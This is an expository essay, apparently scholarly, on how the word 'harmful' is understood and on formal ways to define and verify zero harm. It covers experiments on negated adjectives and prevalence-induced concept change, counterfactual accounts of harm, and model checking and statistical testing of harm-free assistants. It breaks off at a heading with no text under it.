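If any dirt makes a hospital dirty, a hospital that is not dirty must be clean. In *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, Alexandropoulou and Gotzner tested whether people draw this conclusion. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 48, after excluding two non-native speakers of English and ten people who had placed words such as "pristine" at the wrong end of the scale. Participants read an examiner's statements about eight hospitals, such as "The Saint Joseph Hospital is not dirty", and rated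 each hospital's hygiene from 1 ("filthy") to 5 ("pristine"). Seven other scenarios used different sets of adjectives.

Ratings for words like "clean" peaked at 4 and ratings for words like "dirty" at 2. "Not dirty" should then also have received a 4. Many participants did give it a 4, but many others chose the middle of the scale, and its ratings differed statistically significantly from those for "clean". "Not clean" also received some middle ratings and differed significantly from "dirty". Participants apparently considered some of the hospitals neither clean nor dirty.

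This looks like the gap between "harmless" and "harmful", but it need not come from the meanings of the words. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner cite the linguist Laurence Horn's principle that speakers use a longer expression when the shorter one would suggest too typical a case. An examiner who thought a hospital was typically clean would have said "clean", so "not dirty" suggests that its cleanliness is less than ideal, even if the two expressions are true of the same hospitals. By the same reasoning, people who read that a reply is "not harmful" might suspect a little harm even if the phrase strictly means "harmless". This explanation works less well for "not harmless, but not harmful either", where the speaker rejects both words.

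The task may also have encouraged middle ratings. All eight statements appeared together, which encourages people to give them different scores, and a five-point scale has an obvious midpoint. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner accept the first point, and argue that the task made people attend to finer distinctions than usual. One scenario contained "safe", "riskless", "dodgy" and "dangerous", and treated "safe" as stronger than "riskless". Many people would order these the other way round, so a separate result for "safe" would be hard to interpret.

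### When clear cases become rare

The experiments described so far changed the words or the pair of objects. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, kept the question the same and changed how often clear cases appeared. The participants, all Harvard students, judged hundreds of items one after another. In every study, the proportion of clear cases stayed constant for one group and changed along the way for at least one other.

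| Study | Participants | What they judged | Change in the proportion of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | whether a dot is blue | 50% to 6% |
| 2 | 39 | the same, with a warning about the change | 50% to 6% |
| 3 | 91 | the same, some with instructions to be consistent | 50% to 6% |
| 4 | 37 | the same, with a sudden change for some | 50% to 6% |
| 5 | 22 | the same | 6% to 50% |
| 6 | 48 | whether a face is a threat | 50% to 6% |
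| 7 | 84 | whether to allow a research proposal | 33% to 4% |

When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purplish dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue". When blue dots became more common, the reverse happened. Neither warnings nor instructions to answer consistently removed the effect. Offering a chance of a 10-dollar bonus to the most consistent participants reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

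Study 6 used 60 computer-generated faces that ranged from not very threatening to very threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the in-between faces to be threats. In Study 7, which is the closest to judging harm, the students played members of an ethics board and pressed "approve" or "reject" for each of 240 proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. In one ambiguous proposal, participants receive a plant as a remedy for itching, but the plant causes itching. As unethical proposals became rarer, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

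A contextual standard explains this easily. The dots, faces and proposals stayed the same, but the comparison class became milder and the standard fell with it. The drop also fits Lassiter and Goodman's model, in which a word such as "harmful" has a lower threshold when harm is rare.

Study 7 doesn't directly show that the standard for "harmful" moves in this way, though, because the students didn't have to decide whether a proposal was harmful, or even whether it was unethical. A student may have believed all along that itching is a harm and changed their mind only about how much harm a study may do. In that case, the standard for "acceptable" would have moved instead. Such a student could call a proposal "harmful" if it did any harm at all, and still reject more proposals at the end than at the beginning.

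The effect also persisted when participants were told to answer consistently. Two of the four groups in Study 3 received this instruction, and one of them could also win a bonus, but the answers of both groups still changed. By contrast, a speaker who calls a child "tall for a six-year-old" can name the comparison class and choose another. The effect may therefore reflect how people compare things, with no special connection to the meaning of adjectives.

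### A lower standard or a different impression

One leading explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed to describe judgements of this kind. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, explain that it combines two comparisons. One is an item's position between the lowest and highest values that a person has seen, and the other is its rank among them. With R for the position, F for the rank as a fraction and w for the weight of the position, the judgement is:

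J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

An invented example applies this to "harmful". A rater reads 11 replies, one of which causes 5 days of illness per 10,000 users. The rater weights the two comparisons equally (w = 0.5) and calls a reply harmful if J is at least 0.6. The least harmful reply always causes 0 days of illness.

| The other ten replies | R | F | J | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five milder, five worse, up to 10 days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not harmful |
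| nine milder, one causing 10 days | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | harmful |
| nine milder, one causing 50 days | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | not harmful |

In the second row, the reply has moved up in rank because most of the worse replies have gone. In the third, the one remaining bad reply is so much worse that ours looks mild beside it, which cancels the effect. Levari tested a change of this kind in 2022 and, according to Albrecht and Spektor, found that extending the range of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the shift. This strongly supports the theory, and it means that how raters judge the remaining replies depends on how severe the worst ones are as well as on how rare harmful replies are.

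Two explanations fit the verdicts in the example equally well. The rater may judge h accurately but lower the standard s(h) when the other replies become milder, or the standard may stay the same while the reply starts to seem worse. Yes-or-no answers can't separate these explanations because they show only whether the reply meets the standard.

There is some evidence that the impression changes for colours. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference talk abstract, describes an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were without naming them. When 90% of the colours came from one category, the perceived similarities changed as well. Harm may be different if raters see a number, such as two days of illness. That number stays the same whatever the other replies cause, so a rater who changes the verdict has probably changed the standard.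 A rater who reads only the text of a reply has to estimate the harm, and the other replies could distort that estimate.

A simpler possibility is that an item can seem worse just because the previous one was mild, much as lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand. This contrast would occur in every series of judgements, and making clear cases rare would only make borderline items follow mild ones more often.

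### Replications and exceptions

Two later experiments, reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the result for colours, and both range-frequency theory and a rival model predicted its size. FORRT, which is seeking partners for further replications through its web page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, calls the phenomenon robust but asks for new data, ideally from laboratories, to corroborate this.

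Researchers have also looked for the effect in judgements of body size. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study in which an excess of thin bodies changed what participants considered a normal weight among women. The study had 419 participants and tested three hypotheses, but it supported only the first, according to Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychological studies. Albrecht and Spektor add that the effect seems to occur for female bodies but not for male ones. If people responded only to how often they saw each size, the sex of the bodies should make no difference. Expectations learned from the media, for example, may therefore limit how far the standard moves.

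In other tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss more targets when they are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. A suitcase either contains a weapon or doesn't, whereas Levari and colleagues say that "Is this face threatening?" has no objectively correct answer. Checking replies for harm can resemble either task. When harmful replies are rare, a checker looking for banned recipes may miss more of them, while a checker deciding whether advice is harmful may start to object to milder advice.

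Albrecht and Spektor also tested a small long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that processes items in sequence. They trained it to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, with the boundary near 0.5. In a test where one category was rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare category's members but nearly all of the common category's. People in Levari's studies made the opposite error, putting too many items in the rare category. The network had learned from correct labels, and choosing the more common category in uncertain cases is a good way to avoid errors. A network this small, trained only on single numbers, is a poor guide to how a large language model would rate harmful replies.

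### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) uses the term "concept creep" for a similar change over decades. Concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma have expanded to include cases they once excluded. Levari and colleagues give the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion. Some people now also apply it to making too little eye contact.

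Levari and colleagues suggest that such concepts may expand because the clearest cases have become rarer. Their experiments show that this could happen within an hour, but not that it caused the changes since 1960. People may also begin to call an experience harmful because researchers discover that it does lasting damage, which raises people's estimate of h without changing the standard. A concept can also expand to cover new kinds of harm, such as harm to a person's reputation, without a lower standard for the old kinds.

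### Testing "harmful" with the request task

None of these experiments used the word "harmful", but the request task is easy to adapt. Participants could act as moderators who see two replies from a health-advice assistant, along with the number of days of illness each causes per 10,000 users. The experimenter then says "Remove the harmful one", and participants either remove a reply or explain why they can't. The table gives the predictions for four pairs. The last column assumes that context has set the standard at 10 days and that the request cannot change it.

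| Days of illness | Any harm counts | Standard moves as freely as for "long" | Standard stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | remove the second | remove the second | remove the second |
| 0 and 2 | remove the second | remove the second | refuse |
| 2 and 30 | refuse | remove the second | remove the second |
| 300 and 900 | refuse | remove the second | refuse |

Each of the three accounts predicts a different pattern across the four pairs, though no single pair separates all three. The same participants should also judge "the long one" and "the spotted one", to confirm that they shift the standard for "long" but not for "spotted". Asking them to "remove the more harmful one" would check that they are reading the numbers, since they should always be able to comply.

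The results could also be mixed. Syrett and colleagues note that evaluative adjectives such as "fat" and "pretty" tend to require at least a certain amount of the property, even in requests of this kind. If "harmful" is similar, its standard might shift between 30 and 900 days but not fall as low as 2 days. Participants would then refuse the request only for the pair with 0 and 2 days.

Imprecision could also hide a minimum standard. Participants who think that any harm counts might ignore the 2 days in the third pair and remove the other reply. The experimenters could detect this by varying the order of the pairs. Participants who have just removed a reply for causing 2 days of illness will find it harder to ignore the same 2 days in the next pair, just as children who had seen a full jar were less willing to accept one that was not full. The experimenters could also measure response times,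 although Syrett and colleagues found the delay in children and with maximum-standard adjectives.

The wording of the harm also matters. "Two days of illness per 10,000 users" describes a tendency, and people may tolerate some harm before they call a tendency harmful. A second version could describe what happened to one user on one occasion, with the same numbers of days. If participants refuse "the harmful one" more often in that version, the any-harm reading would fit single occasions better than tendencies.

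Researchers could put the same requests to a language model, starting a new conversation for each pair so that earlier pairs do not influence the answer. They could then ask the model to rate the same reply, with the same stated harm, first among mild replies and then among severe ones. If the rating changes, the model's judgement depends on the comparison class.

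## Where zero harm lies

The health-advice replies did zero harm if they caused no additional days of illness. "Additional" implies a comparison with a baseline outcome. The any-harm reading therefore still requires choosing a baseline, because without one nobody can tell whether a reply did more than zero harm.

Harm depends on the difference between a person's level of health and a second level, which someone has to choose. *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* observes that the verb "harm" marks no distinct point on the scale of health, so a person's level of health alone does not determine where zero harm lies.

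### Three baselines

Suppose a user with a worsening condition follows the assistant's advice and ends up with a welfare of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100. There are at least three outcomes to compare this with:

- What would have happened otherwise: without the advice, the user would have seen an excellent specialist and ended up at 70.
- How things stood before: the user's welfare was 65 when they asked.
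- What the user was owed or could normally expect: under ordinary care, the user would have ended up at 50.

| Baseline | Welfare at the baseline | Welfare with the advice | Harmful if any harm counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advice | 70 | 60 | yes, by 10 |
| Before the advice | 65 | 60 | yes, by 5 |
| Ordinary care | 50 | 60 | no |

Two people who agree on all these numbers, and agree that any harm makes advice harmful, can still disagree about whether this advice was harmful.

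Comparing the result of the advice with what would have happened without it isolates the difference the advice made. But that comparison involves events that never took place, and it depends on the user's luck. If this user had lacked access to a specialist, the same advice with the same result might have been a benefit.

The user's earlier welfare is easier to observe, but comparing against it mixes the effects of the advice with those of the illness. If the user fell from 65 to 60 but would have fallen to 20 without the advice, the advice prevented most of the loss, yet the comparison still shows a loss of 5. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) raises this problem for an "event-based" account, on which people suffer harm when they lose some of a basic good. If an AI assistant manages someone's investments, that account does not distinguish losses caused by the assistant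 from losses caused by the market.

Ordinary care is a natural baseline for judging whether someone did their duty. But where ordinary care is bad, nearly everything counts as harmless by that baseline.

Some philosophers avoid comparisons by defining harm as causing someone something bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings arguably harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not bad in itself.

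### Net and gross harm

A baseline fixes the zero, but it doesn't determine how to measure things that leave people better off. Let u(x) be a person's welfare with x, and let b be their welfare at the baseline. There are two obvious measures:

- net harm: h(x) = b − u(x)
- gross harm: h(x) = max(0, b − u(x))

Compared with the specialist, the advice does 10 units of harm, whether net or gross. Compared with ordinary care, its net harm is 50 − 60 = −10 and its gross harm is 0.

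Net harm counts benefits as negative harm, so zero lies inside the scale. If benefits have no upper limit, the scale has no lowest degree, and on Kennedy's theory "harmful" must be a relative adjective. If benefits do have an upper limit, the lowest degree is below zero. For example, if welfare is limited to 100 and the baseline is 70, the lowest degree of net harm is −30, for advice that raises the user's welfare to 100. Kennedy and McNally's condition for a minimum-standard adjective, g(x) > min(S), would then make all other advice harmful, even advice that benefits the user.

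The lowest degree of gross harm is zero, so the same condition becomes h(x) > 0. This any-harm reading is equivalent to u(x) < b, so "harmless" applies to everything that leaves the person at or above the baseline.

In Qing's account of "profitable", the standard can be a zero inside the scale. "Harmful" could likewise have an exact standard of zero even if it measures net harm, which would be another way to get the any-harm reading. Qing lists "harmful" among words whose endings suggest such a standard, though he admits that endings are not fully reliable.

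Qing also allows context to supply the zero. A watch is fast if it is ahead of the standard time, and a guest is late if they arrive after the agreed time, which can change with every appointment. "Harmful" may work like "late", in that any amount above zero is enough, but people first have to agree on the baseline.

In everyday use, "harmful" seems to measure gross harm, since a vitamin does not sound more harmless than a sugar pill. Comparisons with "slightly" and "much" also suggest this. If "harmful" measured net harm, a drug that does a little harm could be slightly more harmful than the sugar pill but much more harmful than the vitamin. That sounds wrong, but it sounds fine to say that a company with a tiny profit is slightly more profitable than one that breaks even and much more profitable than one that loses 100 million dollars.

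The difference between the measures matters more when a reply affects many people. Suppose some advice raises the welfare of 90 users by 10 each and lowers that of 10 users by 30 each. Average net harm is (300 − 900) / 100 = −6, so the advice looks beneficial. Average gross harm is 300 / 100 = 3, because one user's gain doesn't cancel another's loss. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected change in welfare equals the expected benefit minus the expected gross harm, which here is 9 − 3 = 6. Advice that raised everyone's welfare by 6 would have the same average effect and do no harm. A developer who publishes only average improvements therefore doesn't show whether the advice harmed anyone.

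### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. For an action a in circumstances c with outcome y, the harm is:

h(a, c, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, c, y) · max{0, U(ā, c, y′) − U(a, c, y)}

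Here ā is the default action, Y(ā) is the outcome it would have had, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum is over every possible outcome y′, or an integral if outcomes are continuous. P is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given what actually happened. This is a gross measure, because outcomes worse than the actual one add nothing to the sum. Its zero point is whatever outcome the default action would have had.

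Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. So 80% of patients survive under either treatment. U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

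Survival rates alone could not show this difference. The calculation requires a causal model that specifies how each patient would have responded to each option. In this model, a patient's chance of recovering untreated is independent of how they respond to either treatment.

Which actions have zero harm depends on the default action. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives no treatment. If treatment 1 is the default, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the share of patients who would die untreated but whom treatment 1 would cure. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is doing nothing, so doing nothing has a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition, just as researchers choose what to compare a new drug with.

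### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d, which is a level of welfare and need not result from any particular action. An action x with outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: for some alternative x′ and outcome o′, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

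H1 requires the person to end up below the default. H2 requires the action x, rather than an alternative x′, to have caused an outcome o that is worse than another outcome o′. "Caused" is a technical term here, with three conditions. Both x and o must have happened, x must contain nothing superfluous, and replacing x with x′ must lead to o′ when some set of other facts is held as it actually was. If that set is empty, the last condition is the ordinary question of what would have happened otherwise.

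Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. The waiter would have been better off with a tip, so H2 holds everywhere. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, d is plausibly the utility of receiving a tip. H1 then holds too, and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where waiters do not expect tips, d is the utility of receiving none, so there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d and accept that reasonable people can disagree about it. They suggest that when people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, they are disagreeing about the default.

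The same three researchers add an amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022):

h = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

This measure of harm uses the alternative and outcome that give the highest value, and is 0 if the action did not cause the outcome. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is 100 dollars, the customary tip is 20 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default d is 0.2. Alice has only 5 dollars and leaves 1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have left the customary tip. If she leaves all 5 dollars, she does no harm, even though the waiter ends up below the default.

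This formula can reproduce all three verdicts on the health advice. Suppose the only alternative would have left the user at 70. If d is 50, the level for ordinary care, the harm is 0. If d is 65, the user's earlier welfare, the harm is 5. If d is 100, the level for perfect health, the harm is 10, because the alternative would not have brought the user above 70.

Moving the default can also change which option does the least harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can either take a drug that keeps them stable or have an operation that will probably cure them but might kill them. If the default is full health, the drug does more harm as long as the operation's risk of death is below one half. If the patient is used to life on the drug and the default is their present condition, the drug does no harm and the operation is more harmful.

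The default can also be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present worth 15 to 20 dollars, a cheaper one counts as a harm and a more expensive one as a benefit, while one in that range is neither. Harm reaches zero at 15 dollars but benefit begins only above 20, so benefit is not simply negative harm.

### Failing to help

On the counterfactual comparative account, every failure to help seems to be a harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than he would have been with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is for Alice to keep the clubs. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for them, the default would be to hand them over. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility d at the utility of not getting clubs, unless the person is, say, a golfer's caddy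 who has received a new set every season.

Both replies give plausible verdicts, but their baselines depend on a moral judgement. We must decide whether Alice owed Bob the clubs before we can use either formula to determine whether she harmed him.

A default utility, d, has trouble distinguishing doing harm from failing to help. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve clearly harms Bob, so d must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he would have avoided the robbery if she had given him a club. Beckers and colleagues allow d to vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context, so the same d applies to both. Default actions avoid the problem because Alice and Eve can each have a different one.

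Default actions face a different objection. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They prefer to use being cured as the default and to compare each treatment with every alternative. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four fifths would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease.

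Richens and colleagues answer that a drug's harms are normally measured against a placebo, and that a treatment which works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial, not harmful. They also choose the action with the highest expected value of U − λh, rather than minimising harm alone, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause harm than to miss an equal benefit. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treating nobody is better than treatment 2 only if λ is greater than 3.

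In another objection, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that if following the guidelines is the default action, there is no harm under the definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not the morally right action, and that the comparison in this case should be with giving no treatment.

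The same choice arises when an assistant refuses to answer a medical question. Refusing can be harmful if the default is a competent answer, but never if the default is a refusal, however badly the user needed help.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so a simple counterfactual comparison gives zero harm, although the heart attack surely harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers and colleagues handle it through their definition of "caused", which lets them imagine that he had no heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He then survives, so H2 holds, and H1 holds if the default is being alive.

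Richens and colleagues instead measure harm along selected causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, this measure excludes the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour and includes only the direct harm, the loss of the clubs.

Each method has a drawback. Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets people tailor the result. Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can lead us to find harm where there was none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him, but if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts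 as having harmed him.

### Preventing something worse

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0.5 to hitting the fence, 0 to hitting the car and 1 to no injury. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob, because if we hold fixed that it did not hit the other car, he would have been uninjured had it not hit the fence.

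They distinguish this from strict harm, which requires a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′

Without the swerve, Bob's utility would have been 0, so the car did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could then have avoided both the fence and the collision. If alerting him is one of the alternatives and he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on the default and still disagree about strict harm, because they disagree about what else the car could have done.

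Richens and colleagues doubt that one formula can cover all such cases. In one of their examples, a thief steals one dollar from a man, which prevents a second thief from stealing two. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal structure is the same, but people tend to say that the thief harmed the man and that the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues explain this by distinguishing direct harm from total harm, which includes the effect of preventing something worse. The theft and the shooting both do direct harm, but neither does any total harm.

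Similarly, suppose a user is determined to take a dangerous drug, and an assistant persuades them to take a milder one that makes them slightly ill. The reply does some direct harm but no total harm compared with saying nothing. A rule against any harm at all would forbid the reply if "harm" means direct harm and allow it if "harm" means total harm.

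## Specifications in which any harm counts

The any-harm reading is easy to write as a formal requirement. A system passes through a series of states, and each series it could pass through is a run. Let h(s) be the harm that exists in state s, measured as gross harm so that it never falls below zero. A specification can then state the requirement in two ways:

- for every run: h(s) = 0 in every state s that the run passes through
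- as a probability: P(the system reaches a state s with h(s) > 0) = 0

Neither version needs a unit of harm or a way of weighing illness against debt, but the developer has to supply three other things:

- A zero, which depends on the choice of baseline.
- A complete list of harmful outcomes. If the list includes illness but not debt, a reply that ruins somebody financially counts as harmless.
- A model of the system and its users that leaves out no possible path. If users could misread a dose but the model has no such path, an assistant that makes people ill can pass the check.

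A developer who is unsure whether a path is possible should include it in the model. Including an impossible path can make a harmless assistant fail, but that is less serious than letting a harmful one pass, which can happen when a possible path is left out.

### A small Markov chain

A Markov chain is a model in which a system moves between states at random, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In an invented chain for a health-advice assistant, the assistant starts in the state "working". At each step it makes one of three moves:

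| Move from "working" | Probability |
|---|---|
| finish safely | 0.9 |
| continue working | 0.0999 |
| cause harm | 0.0001 |

The shortest path to harm takes one step and has a probability of 0.0001. Another path continues once and then causes harm, with a probability of 0.0999 × 0.0001, or about 0.00001. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) defines the probability of reaching a state as the total probability of all paths that reach it. A checker doesn't have to work out that total here, because the shortest path alone contributes 0.0001 and no path can contribute less than zero. The total is therefore above zero, and the assistant fails.

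Making the harmful move rarer doesn't change the verdict unless its probability falls all the way to zero:

| Version of the assistant | Chance of harm at each step | Path to harm? | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careless | 0.05 | yes | no |
| original | 0.0001 | yes | no |
| improved | one in a trillion | yes | no |
| harmful move removed | 0 | no | yes |

The careless version is 50 billion times as likely to cause harm at each step as the improved one, but both get the same verdict, as expected under a minimum standard. A developer therefore gets no credit under the requirement for reducing a risk without eliminating it.

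The two versions of the requirement give the same result for this chain, but they would differ if leaving a user waiting forever counted as harm. The assistant could continue working forever, but the probability of continuing n times in a row is 0.0999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The endless run is therefore possible but has probability zero, so it would violate the "every run" version and not the probability version. Harm that occurs after a finite number of steps violates both, because multiplying finitely many positive probabilities never gives zero.

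### Checking without probabilities

The graph of a chain has a node for each state and an arrow for every possible move. To check the requirement, a program marks the starting state, then every state that an arrow reaches from a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The requirement holds if no marked state is harmful and fails otherwise. The search always ends if the chain is finite, and it doesn't use any probabilities.

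*Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) restates the general result behind this method. If two finite chains have the same graph, the probability of reaching a given set of states is 0 in both or in neither, and the same holds for 1. Computer scientists call questions about whether a probability is 0 or 1 "qualitative". PCTL, a formal language for requirements on probabilistic systems, has a qualitative fragment that allows only the thresholds 0 and 1 (*Probabilistic regular graphs*, 2010). The probability version of the any-harm requirement belongs to that fragment.

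In infinite chains, whether harm is certain can depend on the probabilities. Suppose a person's savings rise or fall by one dollar at each step, with no upper limit, and harm occurs when they reach zero. If falls are at least as likely as rises, the savings will reach zero with probability 1. If rises are more likely, they might never reach it, although the graph of possible steps is the same. Whether harm has probability zero still depends only on the graph, but a search through infinitely many states may never finish.

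Checking only the graph is useful when nobody knows the probabilities. A developer may not know whether one user in a hundred or one in a million misreads a dose, but the verdict is the same either way. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) notes that qualitative answers are more robust than quantitative ones to changes in a model's probabilities.

The developer needs to know which moves are impossible. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) covers chains whose probabilities are unknown parameters. The set of states with no chance of reaching the target stays the same as long as the graph does, but setting a parameter to zero can remove an arrow from the graph and so change that set. A developer who knows only that the chance of a misreading is somewhere from 0 to 0.0001 can't tell whether the assistant passes, because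 it passes at 0 and fails at every other value in that range.

The check is much less useful when every path is possible, which is often the case with language models. These build a reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally give every token in their vocabulary a probability above zero. If the model picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, any text up to the length limit is a possible reply, including instructions for making a toxic gas. A model that rarely produces harmful replies then fails the check, as does one that often produces them. Developers can remove arrows by excluding unlikely tokens or by letting the assistant choose only from a list of approved replies. A filter that catches 99.99% of harmful replies removes no arrow if any harmful reply can still get past it.

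### Solvers that allow a numerical error

Graphs suit harms that either happen or don't. Other harms are quantities given by a formula, such as the damage from an overdose delivered by an automatic pump. To prove that the pump does no harm, a developer can use a solver, a program that searches for solutions to formulas, to look for a permitted input x for which h(x) > 0, where h(x) is the amount of harm that results from x. If the solver establishes that there is none, it returns "unsat" (short for "unsatisfiable"), and the developer has a proof.

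No solver can do this exactly for every formula. Once formulas may contain the sine function, for instance, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure always reaches the right answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore propose solvers that allow a small numerical error, δ, which the user chooses. For formulas whose variables have fixed limits, a δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

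- unsat: the formula has no solution.
- δ-sat: a slightly weakened version of the formula has a solution.

Their companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, weakens a condition of the form t > 0 to t > −δ, so the search for h(x) > 0 becomes a search for h(x) > −δ. Because h is never below zero, every input satisfies the weakened condition, including harmless ones. "δ-sat" is therefore a correct answer even for a harmless pump. "Unsat" is also correct for that pump, and a δ-complete solver may return either answer when both are correct. The developer might get the proof but cannot rely on getting it. A smaller δ does not help, because h(x) is greater than −δ for every positive δ.

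The procedure that Gao and colleagues use to prove their main theorem would never certify the pump. For this formula, it in effect estimates the highest value of h and rules out a solution only if the estimate is below zero by roughly half of δ. For a harmless pump, the highest value of h is exactly zero, so the procedure never rules out a solution.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is a useful warning, since a system that would become unsafe after a tiny disturbance is hardly safe in practice. This is reasonable for a bridge that carries exactly its maximum load. But for h(x) > 0, the solver can return "δ-sat" for every system, so the warning doesn't distinguish fragile systems from robust ones.

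The problem comes partly from how the developer measures harm. Gross harm, max(0, b − u(x)), is zero both for a large benefit and for no effect. The developer could instead ask for an input whose net harm, b − u(x), is above zero, which the solver weakens to b − u(x) > −δ. If every input leaves people better off than the baseline by at least δ, no input satisfies this condition and the solver must return "unsat", which proves that gross harm is always zero. This doesn't work if any input leaves someone exactly at the baseline, as when the pump rightly gives no dose.

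### What harmless tests prove

A developer without a reliable model can test the assistant instead. One harmful reply shows that the requirement fails, but no number of harmless replies shows that it holds. Suppose 10,000 independent tests, representative of ordinary use, produce no harm. If the chance of harm in each test is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

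(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

Statisticians call the approximation 3/n, for n tests, the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* introduces it to surgeons, citing a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. For an assistant that has a million conversations a day, a limit of 3 in 10,000 allows 300 harmful conversations daily. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would take three trillion harmless tests, and even then the chance of harm might not be zero.

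Testers can easily miss a path to harm in the Markov chain. If they observe 10,000 separate steps from "working", the probability that none causes harm is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the test finds nothing wrong with an assistant that breaks the requirement.

Bayesian methods combine the test results with a prior, which expresses what someone believed before the tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare these methods with the rule of three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They find that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice, and they recommend using all the available information to form the prior.

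The prior matters especially for the claim that p is exactly zero. If a developer spreads belief smoothly over all values from 0 to 1, the probability that p is exactly zero is zero and stays zero after the tests. Another developer might put half of the belief on p = 0 and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 1. After 10,000 harmless tests, the probability that p = 0 is 99.99%. But if the other half is spread only over values from 0 to 1/10,000, the same tests raise the probability from 50% to 61%, because an assistant with such a small chance of harm would usually pass them all. The 99.99% figure therefore comes largely from assuming that an assistant that does harm probably does it often.

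### A requirement that may forbid everything

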